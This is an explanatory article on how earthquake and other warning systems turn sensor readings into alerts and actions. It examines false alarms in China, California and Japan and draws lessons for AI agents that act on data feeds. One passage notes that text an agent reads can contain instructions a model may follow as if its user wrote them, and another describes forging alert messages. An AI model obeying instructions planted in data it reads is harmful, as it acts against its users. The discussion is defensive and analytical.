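# AI agents acting on corrupted data, and what public warning systems teach

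## How a reading becomes a warning or an action

Public warning systems turn instrument readings into urgent messages, and sometimes into automatic actions such as stopping a train, often before anyone can check the data. Five seconds after an earthquake struck Yibin, in China's Sichuan province, on 24 August 2026, the Institute of Care-Life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, sent out an alert that gave the magnitude as 7.7. China's national network put it at 4.7. According to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026), the institute's own estimate dropped to 6.4 one second after the alert and to 3.7 a second later.

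The estimate improved almost at once, but the alert had already gone out. The institute explained in Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) that its network generates warnings automatically, before an earthquake has ended, and that some deviation is inevitable. That explains a rough first estimate, but not an error of three units. The institute promised to look for the cause.

An upstream feed is a data source that the system acting on it does not control. A downstream user is a person, organisation or machine that receives a warning or feed and acts on it. Corrupted data is data that is wrong about the world, whatever the reason. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, here often without a person approving each one. An agent that reads an earthquake feed and reroutes delivery lorries is therefore a downstream user of that feed, like a railway whose trains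 brake on an alert.

### From the ground to the phone

A reading starts at a sensor and goes through transmission, interpretation, a decision rule, release, delivery and action. If something has gone wrong, the last step is withdrawal. Earthquake early warning illustrates all of these steps.

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake after it has begun rather than predicting it. They rely on the difference in speed between two kinds of seismic wave. Primary waves, or P-waves, leave the source at about 3.7 miles (6 kilometres) per second and generally do not shake the ground hard. Secondary waves, or S-waves, travel at about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) per second and do more damage. These figures come from the *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* by the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the ShakeAlert system on the American West Coast. Sensors near the source pick up the P-waves,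 and because data travels far faster than either wave, a warning can reach more distant places before the S-waves do.

The warning time at a given place is roughly *D*/*v* − *t*, where *D* is the distance from the source, *v* is the speed of the S-waves, and *t* is the time from the start of the earthquake to the arrival of the alert. In the Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019 in California, ShakeAlert issued its first alert after 6.9 seconds. S-waves travel about 28 kilometres in that time, so anyone closer could have had no warning. At 100 kilometres, the S-waves take 25 seconds to arrive, which leaves about 18 seconds of warning, or 13 if delivery takes five seconds.

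Readings also have to reach a processing centre in time. *Latency of waveform data delivery from the Southern California Seismic Network* (Stubailo, Alvarez and colleagues, 2021) examined how the network's data links performed during the Ridgecrest earthquakes. The links had enough average capacity, since all the data eventually reached the archive, but many could not carry the peak load during the earthquakes. Stations on long or marginal radio links fell behind by tens or hundreds of seconds, and some data arrived too late for one of ShakeAlert's algorithms to use.

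Software then combines the readings to estimate where the earthquake began, how large it is and how strongly the ground will shake in each area. Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake at its source, so each earthquake has only one. The scale is logarithmic, and each additional unit means about 32 times the energy, so the gap between 4.7 and 7.7 at Yibin is a factor of about 30,000. Intensity describes the shaking at a particular spot and decreases with distance. The United States uses the Modified Mercalli scale, which ranks observed effects in Roman numerals, from imperceptible shaking to catastrophic destruction. Japan has its own scale, on which 7 is the highest level. People need to know the intensity where they are, but these systems usually calculate it from magnitude and location, so an early error in either one carries through. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Limitations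 of the Earthquake Early Warning* states that magnitude estimates have limited accuracy, especially for large earthquakes, and that separating near-simultaneous earthquakes is difficult.

A decision rule then compares the estimate with a threshold, the level of evidence or predicted severity at which a system warns or acts. Android phones and alert apps can pass on ShakeAlert warnings for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more to people who could feel at least weak shaking (intensity III), and Android uses more urgent language at intensity V and above. In Japan, a forecast of "lower 5" or above on the country's seismic intensity scale triggers a broadcast to every area where the forecast is 4 or above, according to *緊急情報の同報配信サービスの開発*, an engineering account of the phone carrier NTT DoCoMo's alert service by 中尾, 小野木 and colleagues.

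A person may check the software's output before it is released to the public. For most earthquakes in the United States nobody does, and USGS posts the information automatically if it meets quality standards. *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, USGS's list of its own serious mistakes, says that faster release means more errors and that stricter standards have held back information about real earthquakes.

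*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the standards body OASIS, defines a message format that many alerting systems use. Each message carries a status (actual, exercise, test and so on), a type (alert, update, cancel), a degree of certainty and, optionally, an expiry time. In one of the scenarios behind the design, sensors along a beach exchange readings, and each siren sounds without human involvement when its own data and its neighbours' together indicate a tsunami.

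USGS leaves delivery largely to licensed partners, who receive its message and alert people or trigger machinery. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports that warnings sent through the US government's Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started, while phone apps generally delivered theirs with less than five seconds' delay. Phones did not monitor the broadcast channel during a call, so DoCoMo's engineers designed the network to send the same message repeatedly and each handset to discard the copies. OASIS expects people to take a warning more seriously when it reaches them through several channels. They may well do so, but when every channel relays the same message, their agreement is not evidence that the message is true.

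The actions range from a person taking cover under a table to machinery responding automatically. The Congressional Research Service's examples include lifts that stop at the nearest floor and open their doors, trains that slow, pipeline valves that close and traffic signals that turn red.

A withdrawal, an official message that an earlier warning no longer holds, has to pass through the same channels as the warning. In DoCoMo's system, the agency's cancellation does not list the areas concerned, so the carrier has to store the original alert for a time to know whom to tell. In May 2015, distant earthquakes triggered false reports of earthquakes in California. A USGS seismologist quickly deleted the reports, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers. Even a notice that arrives may be unclear. In OASIS's *CAP Cancel question*, a mailing-list thread from 2019,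 a participant explains that the US National Weather Service uses "Cancel" for alerts that have expired as well as for mistaken ones.

### How much time there is to check

In an interview published by Harvard University (2026), a seismologist says an earthquake warning gives people a few seconds before the shaking, sometimes a minute or two, and close to the source there may be no time at all. A person cannot usefully review a warning that quickly.

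Seismic waves travel about 100 times faster than tsunamis, according to *Tsunami Warning Centers*, by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Scientists on duty around the clock at NOAA's two centres can therefore typically issue a first message within five minutes of an earthquake. They then use sea-level data to verify, adjust or cancel the message, though detecting the tsunami normally takes from five minutes to two hours. Whether they can check the message before the wave reaches land depends on where the tsunami began. A local tsunami can arrive within minutes, but according to NOAA, one took 7 to 8 hours to cross from Russia to the US Pacific Northwest, and the crossing from Chile to Southern California takes about 13 hours.

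An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, and one aimed at a neighbouring country for much less, so a person may have time to look at the evidence behind a warning but seldom has time to wait for better evidence. The public may hear about missiles and earthquakes through the same channel. AFP's *Japan's vaunted alert system runs up against limits* describes J-Alert as including earthquake warnings, in a country that also faces North Korean missiles.

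### The same chain in an AI agent

An AI agent goes from data to action through fewer but similar steps. Data arrives from a feed or as tool output, such as a database reply or a web page. The model interprets the data and produces a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. The result might be a payment, a deleted file or a message to a customer.

| Step | Earthquake warning | AI agent | Where a person may stand |
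|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Seismometer readings | Feed or tool output | Choosing and maintaining the sources |
| Interpretation | Estimate of location, magnitude and intensity | Model's reading of the data | Reviewing the reading, if time allows |
| Decision and release | Threshold, then message | Tool call | Approving the call, or only calls above a set risk |
| Effect | Alert, stopped train | Payment, deletion, message | Supervising, or finding out afterwards |
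| Withdrawal | Cancellation message | Reversing call, where one exists | Noticing the error and ordering the reversal |

The two columns overlap. The OECD's AI incident monitor counts Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses ordinary phones as seismic sensors, as an AI system (*Google's Android AI System Issues Early Earthquake Alerts in Venezuela*, 2026). Most agents differ from warning systems in how they decide to act. A seismic agency can write down its threshold, debate it and change it. An agent's model often interprets the data and chooses the action in a single pass, so there may be no threshold to adjust unless a developer adds an explicit rule outside the model.

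Human review helps only if the reviewer sees something the software missed. In August 2010, automatic software at the University of Utah reported two earthquakes at nearly the same moment. A staff member reviewed one report and confirmed the earthquake as real, but it was an artefact. The university cancelled that report about 35 minutes later, after a colleague had examined the other one.

### Ways for data to be wrong

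The simplest case is malfunctioning equipment. In February 2011, faulty telemetry around Yellowstone produced a series of false earthquake detections over two days. An analyst caught one of them, a magnitude 4.6, within about four minutes of its publication.

Stale data was correct when it was recorded. The Ridgecrest readings that arrived minutes late described real shaking, but software that treated them as current would have been wrong. A frozen feed is harder to spot because it keeps repeating its last good value, so each reading looks normal on its own.

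Mislabelled data may have sound content but a wrong description. In February 2015 the USGS website listed a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Puerto Rico for about ten minutes because of an error during a test at a tsunami warning centre. Two years later a revision to the record of the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake went out to subscribers as a new event, dated 2025. Both errors concern provenance, the record of where data came from, when, and whether it is live, test or exercise data.

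Wrongly processed data begins as a true reading. On 8 June 2026, waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines reached Japan about seven minutes after it struck, and the warning software wrongly attributed them to a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Miyagi. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026), a notice to users of its data, states that no earthquake in Japan at that time reached even intensity 1. A distant earthquake also led to the magnitude 9.9 warning that the agency issued and cancelled in October, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

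Tampered data has been forged or altered on purpose. An intruder with access to an alert feed might take an old exercise message, change its status to "actual" and send it on. OASIS's design requirements include end-to-end authentication, and its format can carry digital signatures, which would expose such a change. But a signature identifies the sender and doesn't show whether the content is true. A valid signature would not have stopped the Puerto Rico error, which came from a genuine warning centre.

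The choice of safeguard depends on whether the data was corrupted by accident or by an attacker. When a warning system relies on one seismograph, lightning or a failing device can produce a false warning. Comparing its readings with those from nearby seismographs will usually reveal the fault, but an attacker who knows about the comparison can forge those readings too. AI agents are also vulnerable because the text they read can contain instructions, which a model may follow as if its user had written them.

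### False alarms and missed events

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, or that is far weaker than the warning says. Yibin is an example of the second kind. An example of the first is from December 2025, when ShakeAlert sent alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that did not happen, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). A missed event is a real event that gets no warning, or too weak a warning. The Congressional Research Service counted 41 public ShakeAlert alerts and 12 missed earthquakes from October 2019 to September 2023. ShakeAlert mislocated seven of the 12 and underestimated the other five, partly because they were at the edge of the sensor network or outside it. The 41 earthquakes that triggered alerts caused only light shaking and little damage, so they are weak evidence of how the system would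 perform in a disaster.

Google's system faced that test in Turkey on 6 February 2023. The first earthquake had a magnitude of 7.8, but the software estimated it at 4.5 to 4.9, an error about as large as the one at Yibin but in the opposite direction. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system sent 469 of its highest-level alerts, when ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. The earthquake struck at 4:17 in the morning, and half a million people got a lower-level notice, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

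Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran the first earthquake through it, and it generated ten million top-level alerts. Rerunning the event that prompted the change is a weaker test than a new earthquake, because the engineers already knew what the result should be. According to Google's own figures, reported in The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026), the system reached 11.4 million people in Venezuela in June 2026, between seconds and two minutes before two very strong earthquakes.

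## How false readings get past the checks

Sensors often fail, so automatic warning systems test their readings before acting on them. California's earthquake warning network has more than a thousand stations. In an average month, about 30 per cent of them need maintenance, from a software update to the replacement of a severed cable, according to the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from the state's emergency services office, Cal OES.

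Five checks matter most here. A quorum rule requires a set number of sensors to agree before the system acts. A range limit rejects values that no earthquake could produce. A waveform test examines the shape of the signal, which differs between real shaking and an electrical fault. An arrival-time test checks whether a single earthquake could have reached each sensor when it triggered. A filter screens out waves from earthquakes too far away to do harm. Each check has let errors through in the United States or Japan, and in one case the check itself produced the error.

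### The Nevada alert of December 2025

On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones across Northern California sounded an alarm for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS had detected no earthquake. The automatic record from ShakeAlert (2025) puts the first message at 8:07:09 Pacific time, though USGS and the press give 8:06. The software forecast moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the message, light shaking in Reno after twelve, and weak shaking in Sacramento, 186 kilometres away. The magnitude estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last, whereas at Yibin it had collapsed within two seconds.

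The alert reached phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts, the University of California, Berkeley's MyShake app, and the phones' own operating systems. The government channel covers areas where ShakeAlert expects at least light shaking (intensity IV) from an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. MyShake and Android also alert areas where only weak shaking is expected, which probably explains why so many phones rang in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles (290 kilometres) from the supposed source. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025) reports that millions received the alert. At least one television station reported the earthquake as news, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*.

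Accounts of the cancellation differ, partly because they give times for different events. Graff (2025) writes in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that USGS took the earthquake off its website moments later. Fang (2025) writes in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that the agency cancelled the alert and deleted the web entry after several minutes. ShakeAlert's automatic record, created at 8:12, still showed magnitude 5.9 and no cancellation, although such a record may have no place for one. At 8:45, 39 minutes after the alarm, USGS announced on X that it had cancelled the alerts, which mattered more than the deletion to anyone who had only the alarm to go by. The Berkeley laboratory followed at 9:55.

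USGS explained on 13 January 2026 that five seismometers near the California–Nevada border had sent data that ShakeAlert's processing centre misidentified as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had malfunctioned. The fifth, in a built-up area, was triggered by local noise, which USGS says is common at such sites but rarely strong enough to matter.

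In FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, says the system needs at least four sensors, about 20 kilometres apart, to trigger an alert. The three stations with bad communications were one too few, but either the broken seismometer or the noisy one could be the fourth, and that morning both triggered. Staff on duty around the clock looked at the data and recognised the alert as false only after it had gone out.

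A week after the alert, before USGS had explained it, Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that a faulty power system at a single station had played a part. Angie Lux, a Berkeley scientist, told Graff that the station had disrupted data transmission and that the system should have discarded the bad data. The two accounts are consistent if the power fault brought down a shared link, but the January explanation does not mention power. USGS called its analysis preliminary and does not appear to have published a final version.

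Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five Democratic members of Congress from California, had written to USGS on 10 December with four questions. They asked why several stations reported shaking when there was none, how ShakeAlert validates anomalous readings, how USGS was working with local emergency managers to limit disruption, and what criteria determine whether the public gets an alert. The January explanation covers the causes well, but it includes little about the safeguards except that they existed and "proved insufficient", and it does not identify which one failed.

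California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the false alert to federal budget cuts and layoffs. The Department of the Interior, which includes USGS, replied that the cause was purely technical. A technical fault and a shortage of maintenance staff could both have contributed, but neither side offered evidence about staffing at the stations involved.

In 2021, ShakeAlert overestimated a real earthquake at Truckee, near Lake Tahoe, warning of magnitude 6 when the actual magnitude was 4.7. Lin reports in *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* that scientists blamed this error partly on Truckee's position at the edge of the sensor network. The December alert was the first sent when there was no earthquake. By MyShake's count, there had been more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

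On 23 March 2026 USGS's automatic system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, this time with magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8. They were scattered from the sea off the Bay Area to Yreka in the far north and Fresno County in the centre of the state, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The apps start to alert people at magnitude 4.5, so no phones sounded an alarm, and only people who read the website or subscribed to the data saw the errors.

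### What a quorum is worth

A quorum rule is powerful when sensors fail independently. Suppose that each of five sensors has a probability *p* = 0.01 of triggering falsely in some short period, and that the system needs four. The probability of a false alert is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.00000005,

or about 5 in 100 million. The factor of 5 is there because any one of the five sensors could be the one that stays quiet, and *p*⁵ covers the case in which they all trigger.

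In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong at the same time. Suppose such a fault has probability *q* = 0.0001 and trips three of the five sensors. A false alert then requires at least one of the other two to trigger by chance, which has probability 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Multiplying by *q* gives a probability of about 2 in a million for a false alert caused this way. The shared fault is a hundred times rarer than a false trigger at any one sensor, yet it causes about forty times as many false alerts as coincidence does.

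A stricter quorum helps, though less than it seems to:

| Sensors required, out of five | False alerts from coincidence, per billion periods | Added by the shared fault, per billion periods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9,900 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Four | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Five | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Both columns fall as the rule tightens, but the shared fault accounts for a growing share of what remains. More reliable sensors also increase that share. With a quorum of four the ratio is roughly 2*q*/5*p*³, so if engineers made each sensor ten times more reliable and left the link alone, the ratio would rise from 40 to 40,000. There would be fewer false alerts in total, but nearly all would come from the link.

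Noisy sites, however, increase the number of false alerts that a shared fault adds. If one of the two unaffected sensors stands beside a busy road and triggers falsely with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, the shared fault adds about 11 false alerts per million periods instead of 2.

These round numbers are meant to show the proportions. If each period lasted ten seconds, the shared fault would cause about six false alerts a year in this one group of sensors. ShakeAlert had one false alert in just over six years across its entire network, so the real probabilities must be far smaller, at least after its other checks remove most bad triggers.

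One remedy is for the software to count communications links instead of sensors. The three stations with the communications fault in December would then have counted as one. Adding the broken seismometer and the noisy station would have brought the total to three, too few for an alert. This remedy would delay alerts where stations are sparse or share equipment, because the software would have to wait for the waves to reach more distant stations. At 6 kilometres per second, each further 20 kilometres adds more than three seconds. USGS says that it is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping detection extremely fast. Another remedy, used in missile-warning systems, is to look for confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

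### One seismometer and a magnitude 9.1

The Japan Meteorological Agency issues two kinds of earthquake message. It sends a warning to the general public only after at least two stations have recorded shaking. It also sends a forecast to subscribers such as factories, which use it to stop machinery quickly, and a recording from one station is enough to trigger it.

At about 17:09 on 1 August 2016, a large burst of noise appeared in the data from a station at Futtsu, on Tokyo Bay. The software issued a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake, with shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese intensity scale. No neighbouring station recorded anything, and the Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled the forecast after 15 seconds, according to its notice that day, *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). Because the reading came from only one station, the two-station rule prevented a public warning.

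The public heard about it anyway, because smartphone apps subscribed to the forecasts. One of them, Yurekuru, told its users that a magnitude 9.1 earthquake was about to strike Tokyo. An agency spokesman said in Terra Daily's *False megaquake alert shakes Tokyo* that the cancellation did not reach some app operators in time. Some trains were also affected. The forecasts were meant for machinery and required no quorum, but in practice they had become public warnings. The Japan Meteorological Agency told its review panel that, in a survey the year before, more than 40 per cent of people in the Tokyo area received them by some means.

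In its guidelines, the Japan Meteorological Agency had already asked providers not to use single-station forecasts to alert people, and had allowed their use for automatic control of machinery only where the operator accepted the risk. Most providers had complied but some had not, and the agency wrote to all of them on 26 August to repeat the request. A factory that stops a production line because of a false forecast loses some output, but the harm can't be contained in the same way when an app uses the same data to tell people in Tokyo to expect a magnitude 9.1 earthquake.

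The cause was a failed power unit, which made the accelerometer's output jump. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016) attributes three false forecasts that day to this kind of failure. The first came at 7:36 a.m., more than nine hours before the one that frightened people in Tokyo. Lightning may have damaged the unit, but investigators found no trace that would confirm this or rule it out.

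On 9 August the agency stopped using all 15 stations that needed the same repair to their power units, because a component that had failed at one station could fail at the others. The precaution could delay detection of a shallow earthquake near those stations by up to about four seconds.

The Japan Meteorological Agency chose range limits as a permanent fix. The software would exclude seismologically impossible amplitudes and cap the magnitude, so that one wild reading could not produce a forecast of an enormous earthquake. Engineers were to have both limits in place by the end of 2016.

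A waveform test is another defence against this kind of fault. Earthquake shaking swings back and forth and contains a mixture of frequencies, whereas a failing power supply is more likely to produce a step, a spike or a flat line. A longer sample would separate earthquakes from faults more reliably, but collecting it would delay the warning, so the test has to work on the first second or two of data.

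### A check that created the error

At 8:33 on 18 August 2025, a magnitude 4.6 earthquake struck in the Enshu-nada sea, off central Japan. Nobody on land felt more than intensity 2. The warning software issued 17 forecasts, and for a while it put the magnitude at 6.4 and predicted intensity 4 in four prefectures. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake releases about 500 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.6.

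The error came from how the software handled readings outside the permitted range. Seabed stations in the area carry two instruments, one measuring velocity and one measuring acceleration. When a reading from either instrument exceeded the limit set in the software, the software classified the waveform as abnormal and held both instruments' readings at their last value for several seconds, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025). At two stations the velocity readings exceeded the limit, so the software replaced the acceleration data with a constant as well.

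The software calculated the magnitude from displacement, the distance the ground had moved, which it obtained by integrating acceleration twice. In a real earthquake, acceleration swings between positive and negative, so most of the movement cancels out. A frozen value *a* keeps the same sign, so over a time *T* it adds a displacement of ½*aT*², which grows until the data resumes.

Suppose the last value was 1 centimetre per second squared and the software held it for three seconds. The calculated displacement would be 4.5 centimetres. Ground vibrating twice a second with the same peak acceleration moves only about 0.06 millimetres from rest, roughly 700 times less. In a real system, filtering would remove part of this false drift. But magnitude depends on the logarithm of displacement, and even a fraction of this error can add a whole unit or more to it.

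The agency corrected the range and brought the two stations back into use a week later. If the software still freezes both instruments when one goes out of range, a stronger earthquake could trigger the same fault. Marking the readings as missing would be safer in this respect, because the software would rely on other stations and not integrate a number that no instrument had measured.

### Arrival times that fit the wrong earthquake

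If waves from one earthquake travel at speed *v*, their arrival times at two stations a distance *d* apart cannot differ by more than about *d*/*v*. For stations 20 kilometres apart and P-waves at 6 kilometres per second, the limit is a little over three seconds. Triggers separated by more time than that must have separate causes. For triggers that pass, the software searches for the location, depth and starting time that best match all the arrivals. A poor match suggests that one of the arrivals does not belong to the same earthquake.

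Checking whether arrival times fit a single earthquake is a weak test when only a few stations have data. An earthquake's source has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time. With four arrival times, software can often find values that match them all closely, even if one of the arrivals is noise. A fifth station gives the software something to check the answer against. But the fewest stations have data in the first seconds of an earthquake, when a warning is most useful.

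On 20 October 2016 a magnitude 5.3 earthquake struck north-eastern Chiba, east of Tokyo. Just before it, a station at Ashikaga, to the north-west, had registered noise. The software treated the two as one event and, in its third forecast, placed a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hundreds of kilometres away, off the coast of Mie and 360 kilometres deep, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *10月20日11時49分頃の千葉県北東部を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). That location fitted the order of the signals, because waves from a deep source far to the south-west would reach Ashikaga slightly before Chiba. The estimated magnitude was higher because a source so far away has to be much larger to produce the same readings.

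The agency does not publish predicted intensities for earthquakes this deep, so it published none for this one. That rule has another purpose, but it blocked the worst of the error. Some private providers calculated their own intensities from the false location and magnitude and published them, which caused some confusion. As in August, the mistake reached people through downstream users of the agency's intermediate data.

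Engineers ran the same data through IPF, a newer location method that the agency was then still developing. It excluded the Ashikaga noise and gave a reasonable location and magnitude. Like Google's rerun of the Turkish earthquake data, this result is encouraging but not an independent test.

A check that looks only at the result can also miss a false trigger, because the result may happen to be right. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, in Northern California, in December 2024, ShakeAlert's first location was only 10 kilometres out. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* attributes part of that accuracy to luck, since a false trigger at one station kept the estimate close to the true position.

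### Real shaking from a distant earthquake

The false forecast of 8 June 2026 mistook the Philippine earthquake for one in northern Miyagi, even though all the sensors were working. They recorded real shaking that was too gentle for people to feel, and the software predicted intensity 4 in the Tohoku region. More data did not make the estimate more accurate. By the final forecast, the software had moved the source inland to southern Akita and raised the magnitude from 5.4 to 5.7, the Japan Meteorological Agency reported.

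A quorum or a range limit does little to stop software from mistaking a distant earthquake for a local one. Many stations record the same waves, so they agree with one another, and the readings are well within the range of ordinary earthquakes. Software has to recognise a distant source from the waves themselves. High frequencies fade over long distances, leaving slower vibrations. The waves also rise steeply from deep inside the Earth, so they cross a network faster than waves from a shallow earthquake nearby. But a very large distant earthquake may still send enough high-frequency energy to resemble a moderate local one, particularly if the software has only a second or two of data.

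The Japan Meteorological Agency had already faced this problem on 19 August 2018, when waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near Fiji produced a forecast of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake south-east of the Boso peninsula, near Tokyo. Apps passed on predictions of intensity 3 for parts of the Kanto and Tokai regions, although nobody in Japan could feel anything. The agency's *平成30年8月19日09時29分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2018) states that this was not a malfunction and promises work on better ways to identify distant earthquakes. The 2026 notice makes almost the same promise. It is fair to say the software did not malfunction, since it followed its rules, but for a downstream user the data was as wrong as if a sensor had broken.

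The waves took about nine minutes to arrive from Fiji and seven from the Philippines, and American tsunami centres usually send a first message within five. A warning system could therefore use that message to calculate when distant waves would arrive, and require more evidence before issuing a warning until they had passed. The stricter test would also apply to a real local earthquake during those minutes, and people near it would get their warning late or not at all.

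### The cost of ruling a value impossible

The same problem is hardest to solve with plausibility limits, which reject values outside what designers believe possible. The false forecast of August 2016 gave a magnitude of 9.1, while the real earthquake off north-eastern Japan in March 2011 had a magnitude of about 9.0. The first tsunami warnings in 2011 had underestimated that earthquake. A single national cap low enough to block the false value by a safe margin would also have rejected the true one.

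A more selective cap could vary by location. A magnitude 9 earthquake needs a rupture hundreds of kilometres long, which is possible on a major offshore plate boundary but not on a small fault under Tokyo Bay. This cap would still rely on seismologists' estimates of what each fault can produce, and on the software locating the earthquake correctly. In October 2016 the software misplaced a Chiba earthquake in the sea off Mie, where it could have passed a higher limit.

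The result also depends on what the software does with a reading over the limit. It can discard the reading, but in a great earthquake the most extreme readings come from the stations nearest the source, which could give the earliest warning. It can replace the reading with the highest value allowed, which preserves the information that the shaking was severe but still lets a broken sensor set off a severe warning. It can also hold the reading until a neighbouring station confirms it, which would usually happen within a few seconds in a real earthquake. A lack of confirmation takes longer to interpret. In August 2016, the agency took 15 seconds to cancel its warning.

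Experience tends to push designers towards limits that are too tight. Suppose a fault makes a station report an absurd value once in ten years, while real shaking that strong happens there once in a thousand. The station's record will contain about a hundred false extremes for each real one, and a few decades of it will probably contain no real one. Designers can see in the logs every false alarm the limit prevents, but they won't see a missed warning there until the earthquake comes. Adopting a limit also doesn't guarantee that it will work. The agency announced its magnitude cap in 2016, but ten years later it still sent out a warning of magnitude 9.9, larger than any earthquake ever measured.

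## Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning of October 2026

At about 12:38 on Friday 16 October 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, about 160 kilometres underground. Two minutes later, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan to expect strong shaking. According to Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026), the agency forecast shaking of up to intensity 7 in Hokkaido and Tohoku. The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was intensity 1, at Hakodate.

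The warning set off alarms on millions of phones, as CNA reports in *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). Public warnings in Japan mention only "strong shaking" and give no predicted intensity. 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* that forecasts can be off by about one step on the intensity scale, and that the Japan Meteorological Agency wants to avoid sending corrections. This works for ordinary errors, but it also kept the magnitude out of the message. A figure of 9.9 might have made some people doubt the warning, since the highest magnitude on record is 9.5, from Chile in 1960.

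### Two locations for one earthquake

The Japan Meteorological Agency stated in its first notice, *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), issued at 14:00, that its software had placed the earthquake in the Kuril Islands and overestimated the magnitude, and that it was still looking for the cause. 李 and 陈 (2026) report in *错估震级9.9级 日本气象厅再开记者会解释* that officials at a second briefing that afternoon said the software had placed the source farther from Japan than it was. Both statements were correct, because the software had used two different locations. They seem to conflict because the Kuril Islands lie between Kamchatka and Japan.

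The software calculated the magnitude as if the earthquake had struck in the Pacific, east of Kamchatka. It then predicted the shaking as if an earthquake of that magnitude had struck near the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan. TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026) reproduces a map from the agency's second notice that marks both locations and the true source.

A simplified formula shows why this combination is so harmful. A seismometer records how far the ground moves where it stands. To get the magnitude, software has to correct that reading for distance:

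*M* = log₁₀*A* + *c*(*R*), where *c*(*R*) = log₁₀*R* + 0.002*R* + a constant.

Here *A* is the ground movement and *R* is the distance to the source in kilometres. The logarithm of *R* corrects for the waves spreading out, and 0.002*R* corrects for the energy the rock absorbs. These are round numbers for illustration, not the agency's own. Without the constant, the correction is 5.0 at 1,000 kilometres and 7.3 at 2,000 kilometres, so the same reading gives a magnitude 2.3 units higher if the software uses the greater distance.

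To predict shaking, the software calculates ground movement from magnitude, using log₁₀*A* = *M* − *c*(*R*). If it uses the same *R* as it did for the magnitude, the corrections cancel out and the prediction for that station matches what the station recorded, even when *R* is wrong. A wrong location, used consistently, therefore causes limited error near the sensors. If the software uses 2,000 kilometres for the magnitude and 1,000 for the shaking, the predicted movement is about 200 (10^2.3) times too large. The agency said in its second notice that the two calculations should have used the same location.

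The software could have checked for this by comparing its prediction with readings from stations the waves had already reached. The comparison would have had to allow for the stronger S-waves that had not yet arrived, but an error this large would probably still have stood out.

The agency also said the software had applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in Japan to one very far away. In the simplified version, the absorption term is the most likely to cause an error. Waves from a distant earthquake travel deep through the Earth, where the rock usually absorbs less of their energy. A correction based on nearby earthquakes then overestimates this loss, which makes the magnitude too high.

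### The 700-kilometre rule

The agency already had a safeguard against this kind of error because it had made a similar error six years earlier. At 9:36 on 30 July 2020, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Torishima, an island in the Pacific south of Tokyo. Two minutes later the agency warned people in 15 prefectures, from Fukushima to Mie, but no station recorded shaking of even intensity 1.

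The software had placed the source south of the Boso peninsula, near Tokyo, and estimated the magnitude at 7.3. The Japan Meteorological Agency explained on 7 August 2020 that the software had based this estimate on data from Hahajima, an island station more than 800 kilometres from the supposed source. The agency decided to limit the software's magnitude calculations to stations within 700 kilometres of the source. It modified and tested the software, then put the rule into operation on 7 September, 39 days after the false warning.

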